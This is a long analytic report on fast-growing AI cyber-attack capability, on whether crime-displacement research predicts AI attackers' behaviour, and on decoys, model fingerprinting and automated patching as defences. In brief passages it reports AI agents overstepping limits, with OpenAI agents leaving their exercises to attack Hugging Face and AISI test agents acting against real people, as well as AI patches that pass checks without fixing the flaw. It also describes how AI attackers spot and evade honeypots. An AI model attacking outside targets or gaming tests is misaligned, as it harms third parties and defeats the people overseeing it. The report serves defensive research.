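AISI has also measured progress over a longer period. It estimates the length of the tasks that each model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. The tasks involve finding and using weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. Models can use at most 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what newer models can do. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

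AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the length would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

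The exact rate is uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both organisations found that progress had sped up, but they used similar methods and could share the same errors.

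New models also find flaws that older ones missed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, which tests the security risks of AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. Some were in widely used software and mobile devices. A defender who had used the older model to search the same programs and fixed everything it found would still have been exposed.

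Training can use a model's failed attempts to improve it, since developers often reward success and not failure. But a new model may also do better because it is larger or a better programmer. Either way, someone whose attack fails today can wait a few months and try again with a better model, without having learned anything about the defence.

How long attackers must wait depends on which models they can get. The companies that run the best models can monitor and ban customers, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. They cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability, and that the gap has since narrowed. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimates the gap at 4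 to 6 months and expects open-weight models to match Astra during 2027.

### The time to install a fix

Even an attacker with an ordinary model can use a flaw that somebody else has found. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also reveals that the flaw exists. Users are then safe only if they install the fix before attackers work out how to use the flaw.

Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many would have to change their routines. If a company installs fixes once a month and vendors publish them at random times, each flaw stays open for an average of about 15 days after disclosure. That is about 23 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy.

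This comparison is rough, because AISI measured how long a model took to break into a whole network rather than to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. Zero Energy's software was also missing fixes from September 2026 onwards, so a fully updated network might have been harder to enter.

Some equipment can't receive fixes quickly, or at all. Haigh advises organisations to replace such systems or take them offline if they face the internet, and to assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside.

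### Test ranges and defended networks

Zero Energy was a hardened network with automatic protection on its computers, but it had no security team and no other response to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models could do from a foothold inside a network, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could have gained that foothold.

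The range differs from real networks in other ways, some of which make the attacker's task easier and some harder. The simulated network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most companies now rely on. It also had none of the old, forgotten equipment that makes many real networks easier to enter. Haigh says it may have been more secure than many real networks. He thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he says the results are no evidence that a model could avoid detection by a capable security team.

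Two incidents suggest that defenders can stop agents by cutting off their access, though perhaps not before the agents do harm. Hugging Face shut out the OpenAI agents on 13 July, two days after the attack began. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July for unknown reasons, so the incident is poor evidence of how persistent they would have been.

The second incident happened at AISI itself. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test in which agents had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says the team contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. By then, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the test's 122 runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more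 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Where defenders are watching, an attacker's speed matters as well as its success rate. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it for good. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median in Zero Energy, would then finish unnoticed only about 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance is about 20%, and at its fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes, it is 57%. These figures assume that a faster attack is no easier to notice in any given hour. If it is easier to notice, the newer model's advantage would be smaller.

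## Would the limits on human offenders bind an AI attacker?

In most crime studies, protecting a target moved only part of the crime elsewhere, if any. Those results depend on what the offenders were like. A burglar has to travel, knows some streets better than others and can go to prison. An AI agent doesn't face these constraints in the same form, so it may switch targets more readily, but it may also have limits that burglars lack.

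### Why one offence is a poor substitute for another

*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) explains displacement using "choice-structuring properties", the features that make an offence attractive or unattractive to a particular person, including the skill and effort it takes, its risk and its reward. Two offences are good substitutes only if they are alike in the features that matter to that person.

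Imagine a man who steals cash from unlocked cars at night. He needs no tools, meets nobody and has the money within a minute. If the owners start locking their cars, he could burgle a house, but he would have to break in, risk waking someone and sell what he stole. He could rob people in the street, but he would have to threaten them. All three are ways of getting money by theft, yet he may be willing to do only the first. A man who already knows a buyer for stolen goods might switch to burglary without much trouble.

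Hesseling writes in *Displacement* that offenders are most likely to move to another target or offence when they know the target or when the new offence resembles the old one. Motivation also affects whether they move. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, people who steal because of a drug addiction are more likely to turn to other crimes that support it.

Some offenders stop when they are blocked, at least for a while. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, street sex workers told a researcher that they had stopped working rather than moved, because the obvious alternative was too far away.

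### The Jersey City study

Most studies look for displacement only after measuring whether a scheme worked. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) made displacement its main subject. The study covered two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one known for prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. The researchers dropped a planned third area, chosen for burglary, because the police did not apply the measures consistently there.

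The police put far more effort than usual into both areas. In the prostitution area, two officers worked full time, other officers posing as sex workers arrested clients in seven operations, and a fence went up around a wooded spot. Community groups offered social services and drug treatment. In the drug area, a nine-officer task force replaced the usual two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders.

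The researchers drew two rings around each area, one next to it and one further out. These rings got no extra policing, and officers who made an arrest there had to justify it. Trained observers made more than 6,000 observations, each of a single block for 20 minutes, before, during and after the police operation.

*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010) reports that visible prostitution fell by almost 70% in its target area in the first month. In the two rings around that area, it fell by 38% to 64%, depending on the ring and the period, after adjusting for the citywide trend. Visible drug activity fell by 55% in its target area in the first month. It also fell by 33% to 80% in the surrounding rings, but there was so little of it there to begin with that these falls could be due to chance. Neither ring of either area showed displacement.

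The researchers also interviewed 47 people arrested in the prostitution area and 51 arrested in the drug area. Only three sex workers (9.7%) and six of the drug arrestees (11.8%) said they had moved. Most lived near where they worked and knew people there. One sex worker said she always went to areas she knew because she could find help if she needed it. Drug sellers were afraid of other sellers. One explained that moving to a place with an established trade could get them killed because it wasn't their turf.

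Many did change how they worked. Some sex workers stayed off the street by arranging meetings with clients in advance, so the police were less likely to see them. This would have appeared in the street observations as a fall in prostitution.

The interviews probably understate how many people moved, because anyone who had already left the area was less likely to be arrested in it. The observations don't have this problem, but they covered only the nearby blocks. The study also had no comparison areas. The two trades it covered depend on regular places and customers, which gives offenders more reason to stay on one street than a car thief has.

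Weisburd and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall in the rings. The police had removed some of the people who would have offended there. Others did not know where the operation ended or how long it would last, so they could reasonably assume it covered the next block too.

### Which limits would an AI attacker share?

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) examines whether theories of human crime can explain what AI agents do. It notes that theories based on social learning assume something like agency, intention and a capacity to learn, and that nobody has settled whether AI systems have these. Cornish and Clarke's account assumes less, so it can apply to any attacker whose choices respond to effort, risk and reward, even one without intentions in the human sense.

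The table lists the limits on human offenders. The evidence about AI comes from the tests and incidents described in the previous section, except in the last row.

| Limit | Effect on people | Would an AI attacker share it? | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | They stay near places they know | Partly: it has to explore each new network, but this may take only hours | GPT-6.2 Astra solved an unfamiliar test network in a median of 15.4 hours |
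| Skill | Many know only a few methods | Less: one model can use many methods, though unevenly | Models built their own tools in the same test |
| Effort and time | A distant or difficult target isn't worth the trouble | Yes, mainly as the cost of computing | A median run in that test cost $168 |
| Fear of arrest | Some give up and others take more care | Probably not, though a human operator may | No direct test; one AISI range had no penalty for setting off alarms |
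| Attachment to one kind of offence | Other offences seem unappealing or wrong | Probably not from habit, but its goal could have a similar effect | OpenAI's agents left their exercises to attack Hugging Face |
| Social ties | They need local customers and friends, and avoid rivals | Hardly: copies can cooperate at once | About 1,200 of those agents used one message board |
| Uncertainty about how far a defence reaches | They avoid some unprotected places too | Yes, but it may react differently | Decoys have misled AI attackers in tests |

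Effort and fear of arrest probably matter most, because together they can outweigh the gain from switching to another target. Suppose a second target offers a 20% chance of stealing $1,000, an expected gain of $200. A person would spend time worth $100 finding and studying it, and would face a 5% chance of an arrest that would cost $5,000 in lost earnings and legal fees. The expected cost is $100 + $250 = $350, so the person stays away. An AI attacker would spend $170 on computing and face a 5% chance of losing an account worth $50. Its expected cost is $172.50, so the same target is worth attacking.

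These figures are invented, but they show why a low displacement rate among people need not hold for AI. The person could reach the second target as easily as the AI could, but the threat of arrest kept the person away. The AI risked losing an account, which is a much smaller threat.

People still direct many AI attacks. In the spying campaign that used Claude, for example, human operators chose the targets. Fear of arrest can restrain such people, but how much depends on who they are. A state-sponsored team working from its own country has less to fear from the victim's police than a local burglar does.

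### What decoys do to an AI attacker

An AI attacker can be as unsure about a defence as the drug sellers in Jersey City were. Defenders can add to its uncertainty with honeypots, decoy systems built to look like real targets. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested honeypots on web applications with known vulnerabilities.

Before each attack, an AI model studied the application's code and planned decoys for it, such as fake pages and fake login details. During the attack, a simple program followed fixed rules. If a visitor used a fake password, opened a decoy page or sent a suspicious request to a likely weak point, the program sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where the attacker could keep working but could not reach the real one.

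One attacker was ARTEX, an open-source program in which several AI agents work together. Its makers released it in July 2026, and by late August criminals and spies were using it. ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 applications without decoys and none in the 31 valid runs with them. On 20 new applications, decoys reduced its successes from 15 to none. They reduced the successes of Claude Opus 4.8, working alone, from 26 in 40 to 5, although Roh and colleagues had designed the decoys by observing that model on the same applications.

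In about half of its runs against decoys, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real target. It also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, although it had been instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In five of those reports, it correctly identified a different item as a decoy.

These results are good evidence that uncertainty can defeat an AI attacker, but it worked differently than in Jersey City. Uncertainty there also protected blocks that had no extra police, because offenders avoided them. ARTEX avoided nothing and attacked the wrong copy of the application, so the uncertainty protected only that application.

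Decoys might protect other targets if attackers come to expect decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that an AI agent can abandon a system it suspects and turn to another, but may already have used much of a limited budget on the decoy. If decoys were common, an attacker would have to use part of its budget to check every target, including real ones with no decoys nearby.

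This protection could fade quickly, because an attacker can learn what decoys look like. In one test, an AI agent called Rouxii identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19% when they did not. Once someone has written such a list, it can be reused. Roh and colleagues also ran each attack only once per defence, and ARTEX had at most 25 minutes. They acknowledge that an attacker that returned under a new identity would be treated as an unknown visitor again. If it kept notes from its first visit, it might avoid the decoys on its second.

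### Limits that people don't have

An AI agent stops when it loses the computer it runs on, whereas a burglar who loses his phone can still break into a house. An agent that depends on a company's model also stops when the company closes the account, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines needs no account. Computing costs limit how many targets an AI attacker can try, but they do little to stop it from switching targets. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for 59 runs, against one network or 59 different ones. An attacker who steals other people's computing might not have to pay for it.

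AI skills are also uneven in ways that people's usually are not. For instance, models that broke some published defences against adversarial examples could not get past code written for an old software library. Such a gap may happen to protect a target that a human expert would find easy to attack. But defenders can't count on it, because they may not know the gap exists and the next model may not have it.

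Attacks that require physical work need a robot or a person. A network connection is enough to move some industrial equipment, as Booz Allen's laboratory test showed, but not to carry a package or climb a fence. An AI attacker could pay someone to do this work or trick them into it. The limits on human offenders would then apply again, because the helper may know only his own town, fear prison or go to the police. Displacement rates for ordinary crime are probably a better guide to this kind of attack than to one carried out entirely online.

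The fourth limit is that many agents may run on the same model, so what fools one may fool the rest. Suppose a decoy fools half of all human intruders, and ten of them come across it independently. The chance that it fools all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If the decoy were equally likely to fool an AI, and ten copies of that AI always reacted identically, there would be a 50% chance that it fooled all ten and a 50% chance that it fooled none. Shared weaknesses therefore make both extremes more likely. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases, because a model's output varies from run to run.

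A defender who catches one copy might also learn to recognise the others. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer something valuable, such as access keys, but first require the visitor to write something. The visitor may have to name the AI model it uses and describe a change it wants to make to the system. The defender then compares the wording with samples from known models. In tests with 15 models, the method identified the right one 90% to 92% of the time. In a separate test with four candidate harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), it identified the right one 92% of the time.

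Some agents had instructions to give a false name, which made the names unreliable. Their writing was still useful evidence of which model they were using. An agent may find it harder to hide how its model writes than a person does to hide their face.

Recognising the model does not identify the attacker, because thousands of honest customers may use the same one. A company that blocked everything written in the model's style would block them too. This matters less inside a decoy, which honest users have no reason to visit. Unless the attacker runs an open-weight model, the model's provider could use the defender's evidence to look for the account responsible. The test was also limited to known models, and an attacker could switch to another.

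If detection did expose every copy, it could restore some of the deterrence that arrest provides. In the earlier example, the AI attacker had a 5% chance of losing a $50 account. If each detection instead ended 100 other runs, each worth $170 of computing, the expected loss would be 5% of $17,000, or $850. The second target would no longer be worth attacking. This would deter an attacker only if the agent, or the person running it, counted the other copies' losses.

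### Would a narrow goal tie an AI to one target?

A human offender's motive limits what they can switch to when one crime is blocked, as it did for the hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba. An AI agent might seem even easier to contain, because someone can give it a single, precise goal and it has no debts or grudges of its own.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on a narrow goal to limit an AI attacker's targets, because OpenAI's agents had a narrow task and still attacked an outside company. A blocked agent may target anything that could help with its task, including sources of information, money or computing power.

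How easily an agent can switch targets depends on how many would satisfy its goal. If it wants the design of one company's turbine, perhaps only the company, two suppliers and a backup service hold a copy. Attacking an unrelated hospital would not help unless the hospital offered a way into one of those four. Defenders could protect all four and leave the agent with few alternatives. An agent that wants $10,000 from anyone has millions of possible targets.

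Even when a goal ties an agent to one target, the agent can still change methods. The sex workers in Jersey City stayed in their area but found clients in other ways, and an agent seeking the turbine design could try a stolen password after failing to exploit a software flaw. A person's motives can last for years, but an agent may not stay tied to a target for long, because an operator can give it a new goal in one sentence.

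### Measuring displacement by AI attackers

The low displacement rates in crime are not a reliable guide to AI attackers, because they come from people who feared arrest, knew few methods and preferred familiar places. An AI attacker shares these limits only in part. Still, an attack on a protected target will reappear elsewhere only if another target serves the attacker's goal, is within its abilities and is worth the computing and the risk of exposure. The displacement rate for AI probably varies a great deal between kinds of attack, and no published figure in the evidence described here measures it.

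A test could show whether an AI attacker moves to other targets when some are protected. Most of the tests so far gave the attacker one network or application, so it could not move to another target. A better test would offer several targets of different value, choose at random which ones to protect, and compare the results with runs in which none were protected. Researchers could then divide the rise in harm at the unprotected targets by the fall at the protected ones, similar to the weighted displacement quotient for crime.

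Suppose attackers cause 60 units of harm at one group of targets and 20 at the others. After the first group is protected, they cause 10 units there and 45 at the others. Protection prevents 50 units of harm in the first group, but half of that harm moves to the others. Total harm still falls from 80 units to 55.

The researchers would need to vary the conditions that might bind an AI attacker:

- the goal, from one particular secret to anything of value;
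- what the attacker can find out about which targets have protection;
- what detection costs it, from a single run to every copy;
- whether it can use notes from earlier runs.

Researchers should record changes of method as well as target, and give human experts the same choices as the AI. If the experts switched less than the AI under the same constraints, fear of arrest alone could not explain the difference.

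Every target, including the decoys, would also need its own score. Roh and colleagues scored ARTEX's attacks on both the real application and the copy, so they could tell an attack that had failed from one that had succeeded against the copy. They also recorded how many dangerous requests reached the real application before the program identified the attacker, because a defence that never failed can still have come close to failing.

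Such a test would need many runs. ARTEX failed against the first set of decoys in all 30 valid runs on applications it had previously broken into, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to 11.6%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 370 runs without a success, and even 1% may be too high if an attacker can easily retry.

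## How far can automatic feedback keep a defence up to date?

A fixed barrier works the same way after a successful attack as before, whereas a closed-loop response measures what is happening, compares it with a set standard and adjusts itself automatically. Nobody has to notice each new attack and redesign the protection, so the defence could in principle keep up with attackers who adapt faster than a committee can.

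### How the loop works

Suppose a website's owner expects about 2 in every 100 logins to fail, and sets a limit of 5. When someone starts guessing passwords, a program responds in four steps.

1. Measure: it counts the last minute's logins and finds that 12 in 100 failed.
2. Compare: 12 is above the limit of 5.
3. Act: it makes every visitor wait ten seconds between attempts.
4. Measure again: if the rate is still above 5, it lengthens the wait to a minute. If the rate has fallen, it removes the wait.

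The fourth step completes the feedback loop by checking whether the action worked and adjusting the defence accordingly. A bank card that locks after three wrong PINs has only the first three steps. It measures (counts wrong PINs), compares (checks the count against the limit) and acts (locks), but there is no check on whether the lock stopped the thief, and the limit stays at three.

The website's defence is still partly static, because an attacker who discovers the limit can stay under it by keeping failures at 4 in 100. Many defences therefore have a second, slower loop that changes the rule. If customers keep reporting stolen accounts while the failure rate looks normal, this loop might lower the limit or give more weight to another sign, such as a login from a new country. The speed of this loop determines how long a new kind of attack keeps working. Neither loop needs a goal beyond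 the standard its owner set, though people dispute whether such a system counts as an agent.

### Payments, email and infected computers

Payment companies run both loops at large scale. *Security at network scale* (Fabara, 2026) describes how Visa's software scores each payment against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds, before authorisation. Visa retrains its models on confirmed fraud, and after finding a threat in one region it often deploys protection worldwide within hours. Stripe introduced nightly retraining in 2018, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*.

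Fabara, Visa's chief risk officer, says that the online fraud rate across its network fell by 8% in 2025. Visa also replaces card numbers with codes that work only for a particular shop or device, so scoring may explain only part of the fall. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the industry in Britain stopped £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. That share seems to leave out scams in which the victim authorises the payment. Including all £1.28 billion of losses lowers it to about 57p.

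Scoring also blocks honest customers. Stripe's *How we built it* says that its software wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent and the software would block about 999 honest ones, so even if it caught every fraud, about half the payments it blocked would be honest. A shop can tolerate that because the customer can usually pay another way, but the same error rate might be unacceptable in a system that could shut down a power station.

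Email filters use similar feedback. A simple filter estimates how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, and updates its estimates when users report a message. In an invented example, "refund" appears in 8% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail, so if half of all mail is spam, a message with that word has an 80% chance of being spam. Spammers then switch to "ref-und", which the filter has no data on. If users report 500 of the first 510 messages with the new spelling, it becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word because honest people rarely write it, but about 500 people have to receive the spam first.

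According to *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), large email providers also use models that learn what normal activity looks like, to catch phishing that gets past fixed rules.

Automatic isolation limits the harm after an intruder gets in. A program on each computer looks for signs of attack, such as a sudden attempt to encrypt thousands of files, and cuts the machine off from the network if it finds one. The defence then keeps checking whether the same signs appear elsewhere. Some honeypots similarly move a suspicious visitor to an isolated copy of an application. Suppose an intruder controls one computer and doubles the number every 20 minutes. A security team that took an hour, as AISI's did to contain its own agents in July 2026, would have eight infected computers to deal with, while a program that acted within a minute would have one.

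### Automated patching in DARPA's contest

Filtering and isolation leave the underlying flaw in place. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs.

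In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, each system looked for inputs that made a program crash, used a language model to write a fix, rebuilt the program and ran the same input again. If the program still crashed, the system used that failure to guide its next attempt. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%.

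DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task, but successful tasks included proving that a flaw existed and assessing reports, as well as writing patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending at $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single system would probably have cost less per flaw, since several teams often paid to fix the same one.

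The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later studied the contest's records in *SoK* and counted 25, 12 of which the systems had patched. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found another 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

Much of the gap between the teams' scores came from systems breaking down. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think it probably crashed two of the leading systems. An attacker might deliberately overload an automatic defence in the same way.

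A patch can also pass every automatic test without properly fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues had two simple AI agents write patches for the contest's flaws. Experts then read the patches that had passed automatic checks, and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions but left its cause in place. Even among the more accurate contest systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

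Newer models have the same weakness. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real bugs. The newest of the three Claude models in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61% of the time. One such patch, for the programming language PHP, stopped the crash by rejecting any unusual input, which also broke legitimate uses.

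In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password report even worse results on six recent, complicated flaws. They conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known ones. They deliberately chose difficult flaws, so their conclusion may not hold for simple ones.

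People also write bad patches. Developers on a training platform failed in a quarter of 805,663 attempts to fix flaws, according to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*. The exercises differed from the flaws in the AI tests, so the failure rates aren't directly comparable, but automated repair shouldn't be judged against perfection.

A bad patch can help an adaptive attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was and how the defender tried to close it. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* describes research by Terra Security, which found that the share of open-source fixes reported broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% within months in 2026. Some of the rise may have come from more people checking.

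### How quickly must the answer come?

The timing of the whole feedback loop matters more than the speed of its fastest part. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a new attack appears every 10 days and the defence takes 4 days to answer it. The target is then exposed 40% of the time. If a new attack appears every day, the defence must answer within 9.6 hours to keep exposure at 40%. If it still takes 4 days, the target is always exposed, usually to four unanswered attacks at once.

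If a new attack appears every *D* days and defenders take *R* days to respond, the defence is exposed for *R* / *D* of the time, up to 100%. This example assumes that attacks arrive on a fixed schedule, whatever the defenders do.

The 4 days might consist of one day to notice the attack, one to write a fix and two to install it. An AI system that wrote the fix in 45 minutes would cut the total to about 3 days and the exposure to 30%. To reach 10%, the defenders would have to speed up the other steps too.

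In practice, those steps can take months. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites research in which serious flaws in applications took an average of about 55 days to fix. Another study found that about half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days. Health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators to look for flaws.

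Attackers can be much faster. In TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, Jamie Thomas of IBM says the time needed to exploit a flaw has fallen from days to as little as 29 minutes, and attacks sometimes begin before a patch exists. The usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready may also become less effective. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build working exploits from clues that are already public.

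### What a learning rule can guarantee

Mathematicians have studied how well a defender can do by learning only from results. In the standard model, the defender chooses one of *N* defences in each of *T* rounds. Each defence has a loss in each round, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst possible harm). After choosing, the defender learns that round's loss for every defence, including those not chosen.

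A rule called Hedge starts by giving all the defences equal weight. After each round, it multiplies each defence's weight by

exp(−η × loss)

where η (eta) sets the speed of learning. The defender then chooses at random in proportion to the weights, so a defence that keeps failing becomes less and less likely to be chosen again.

Regret is the defender's total loss minus the total loss of the best single defence. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives this upper limit for Hedge's regret:

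ln *N* / η + η × *T* / 8

A small η makes the first term large because the defender is slow to abandon bad defences. A large η makes the second term large because the defender overreacts to chance results. The best compromise is η = sqrt(8 × ln *N* / *T*), which gives

regret ≤ sqrt((*T* / 2) × ln *N*)

With 10 defences and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a total failure cuts a defence's weight by about 13%. The defender's total loss is at most about 34 higher than that of the best single defence, or 0.034 a round. Having 100 defences instead of 10 raises this limit only to 48. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (Orabona, 2015) proves a lower bound of the same general form, so no rule can do much better in the worst case.

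The defender needs to know how the unused defences would have performed. A bank can find out by running yesterday's payments through ten fraud models, but a hospital that installed one kind of lock can't tell how another would have held up. If the defender sees only the result of the defence it used, the limit for a standard rule called EXP3 is sqrt(7 × *T* × *N* × ln *N*). In the same example, that is about 401, or 0.4 a round.

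The guarantee also depends on which defences are on the list, because Hedge can choose only from those ten. If attackers beat even the best of them in 60% of rounds, a defender who uses Hedge might lose in about 63%. A more demanding test compares the defender with the best sequence of defences, which can switch as attacks change. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives limits on regret for this case that grow with the number of switches, in one version roughly with the square root. Nine switches would then make the possible regret about three times as large.

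A harder problem is that attackers react to the defence. Suppose a guard keeps changing routes around a warehouse, and thieves watch and strike where the guard isn't. Regret compares the guard's results with how one fixed route would have done against the same thefts. But the thieves would have timed their thefts differently against a fixed route, so the comparison relies on a situation that could never have happened.

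*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes policy regret, which compares the defender's loss with what a fixed defence would have lost if the attacker had reacted to it from the start. The paper proves that, for any learning rule, some attacker can make policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Against such an attacker, the defender's average loss stays above that of the best fixed defence, however long the defender keeps learning.

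The proof uses a very simple attacker, who picks one defence in advance from, for example, ten. If the defender happens to start with that defence, the attacker wins every later round, and otherwise wins none. A defender who starts at random loses about 100 of 1,000 rounds on average, although nine of the ten fixed defences would have lost none. Ordinary regret is zero because every defence does equally well after the first round. This attacker is artificial, but a real one could do something similar by stealing a password in the first round and using it in all the others.

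Arora and colleagues also have a more hopeful result for attackers who react only to the defender's last few choices. If the defender keeps each defence for several rounds and learns from its average loss before reconsidering, policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. When the defender uses EXP3 to choose among ten defences and the attacker remembers one previous round, the formula's limit on policy regret per round is still higher than the largest possible loss after 1,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. After a million rounds, the limit is about 0.11.

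An attacker with permanent notes has no such limit on memory. Defenders can make old notes less useful by changing passwords and rearranging networks, but we can't tell from the theory how much this would help. The theory also conflicts with the timing example, because a defender should answer new attacks quickly but may have to keep a defence in place for a while to see how attackers respond to it.

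### Where feedback fails and what can help

Automatic feedback can correct only the failures it measures. Some patches stopped a crash without fixing the underlying flaw, and they passed because the test checked only for crashes. Similarly, Which? suggests that British fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid triggering banks' defences.

Defenders can estimate what share of attacks they miss by planting harmless ones, as the organisers of DARPA's contest did with flaws. The competing systems missed 9 of the 63 planted flaws, or one in seven. The miss rate could be much higher for attacks unlike the planted ones, so defenders should also check a random sample of the events their system let through.

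Delay can make a feedback loop overreact as well as leave a target exposed. A bank that learns of each fraud a month late and tightens its rules every day until the reports stop will keep tightening for a month after the fraud has ended, blocking more and more honest customers. Smaller adjustments would reduce the overreaction but slow the protection. It is often better to start with a quick, reversible measure, such as holding suspicious payments for an hour, and follow it with a permanent fix. Installing updates automatically can also save weeks if owners can undo a faulty one.

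Attackers can poison the data from which a defence learns. Suppose 1,000 users of a spam filter rate messages containing a certain phrase, and 900 call them spam. A spammer with 2,100 fake accounts then marks the same messages as safe, which cuts the share of spam ratings from 90% to 29%. If ratings from new accounts count a tenth as much, the share falls only to 74%. Patient attackers could let their accounts age, so the filter's operator should also keep a separate set of trusted examples, reject any update that does worse on them, and save earlier versions to restore.

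False alarms can exhaust the people and computers that handle them, as the IRA's hoaxes did to Belfast's bomb disposal teams. According to TechRadar, the software project curl stopped rewarding people for reporting flaws after a flood of poor and sometimes invented reports, many of them AI-generated. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source rewards programme on 1 October 2026 for similar reasons. Most of the people who sent these reports probably wanted the money, but a hostile agent could send false reports to hide a real one.

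One remedy is to demand evidence that is hard to fake, such as an input that crashes the program. DARPA's scoring also penalised inaccurate submissions, and the penalty moved Theori from second place to third.

False alarms are more dangerous when the response does harm. An intruder who can make a hospital's computers look infected could use automatic isolation to shut the hospital down. The hospital could limit how many machines a program may disconnect in an hour, and require a person's approval before it disconnects any that keep patients alive. But someone then has to be available to approve, and the wait gives an attacker more time on the machines that matter most.

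Some harms are too large for a society to learn about by trial and error. British banks can learn from each fraud because they record millions a year and most are small. A society cannot let an engineered pathogen spread a few hundred times to find out which defences work. The mathematical results don't remove this problem, because they measure regret in units of the worst possible loss. If one round could cost $1 billion, a regret limit of 34 means $34 billion.

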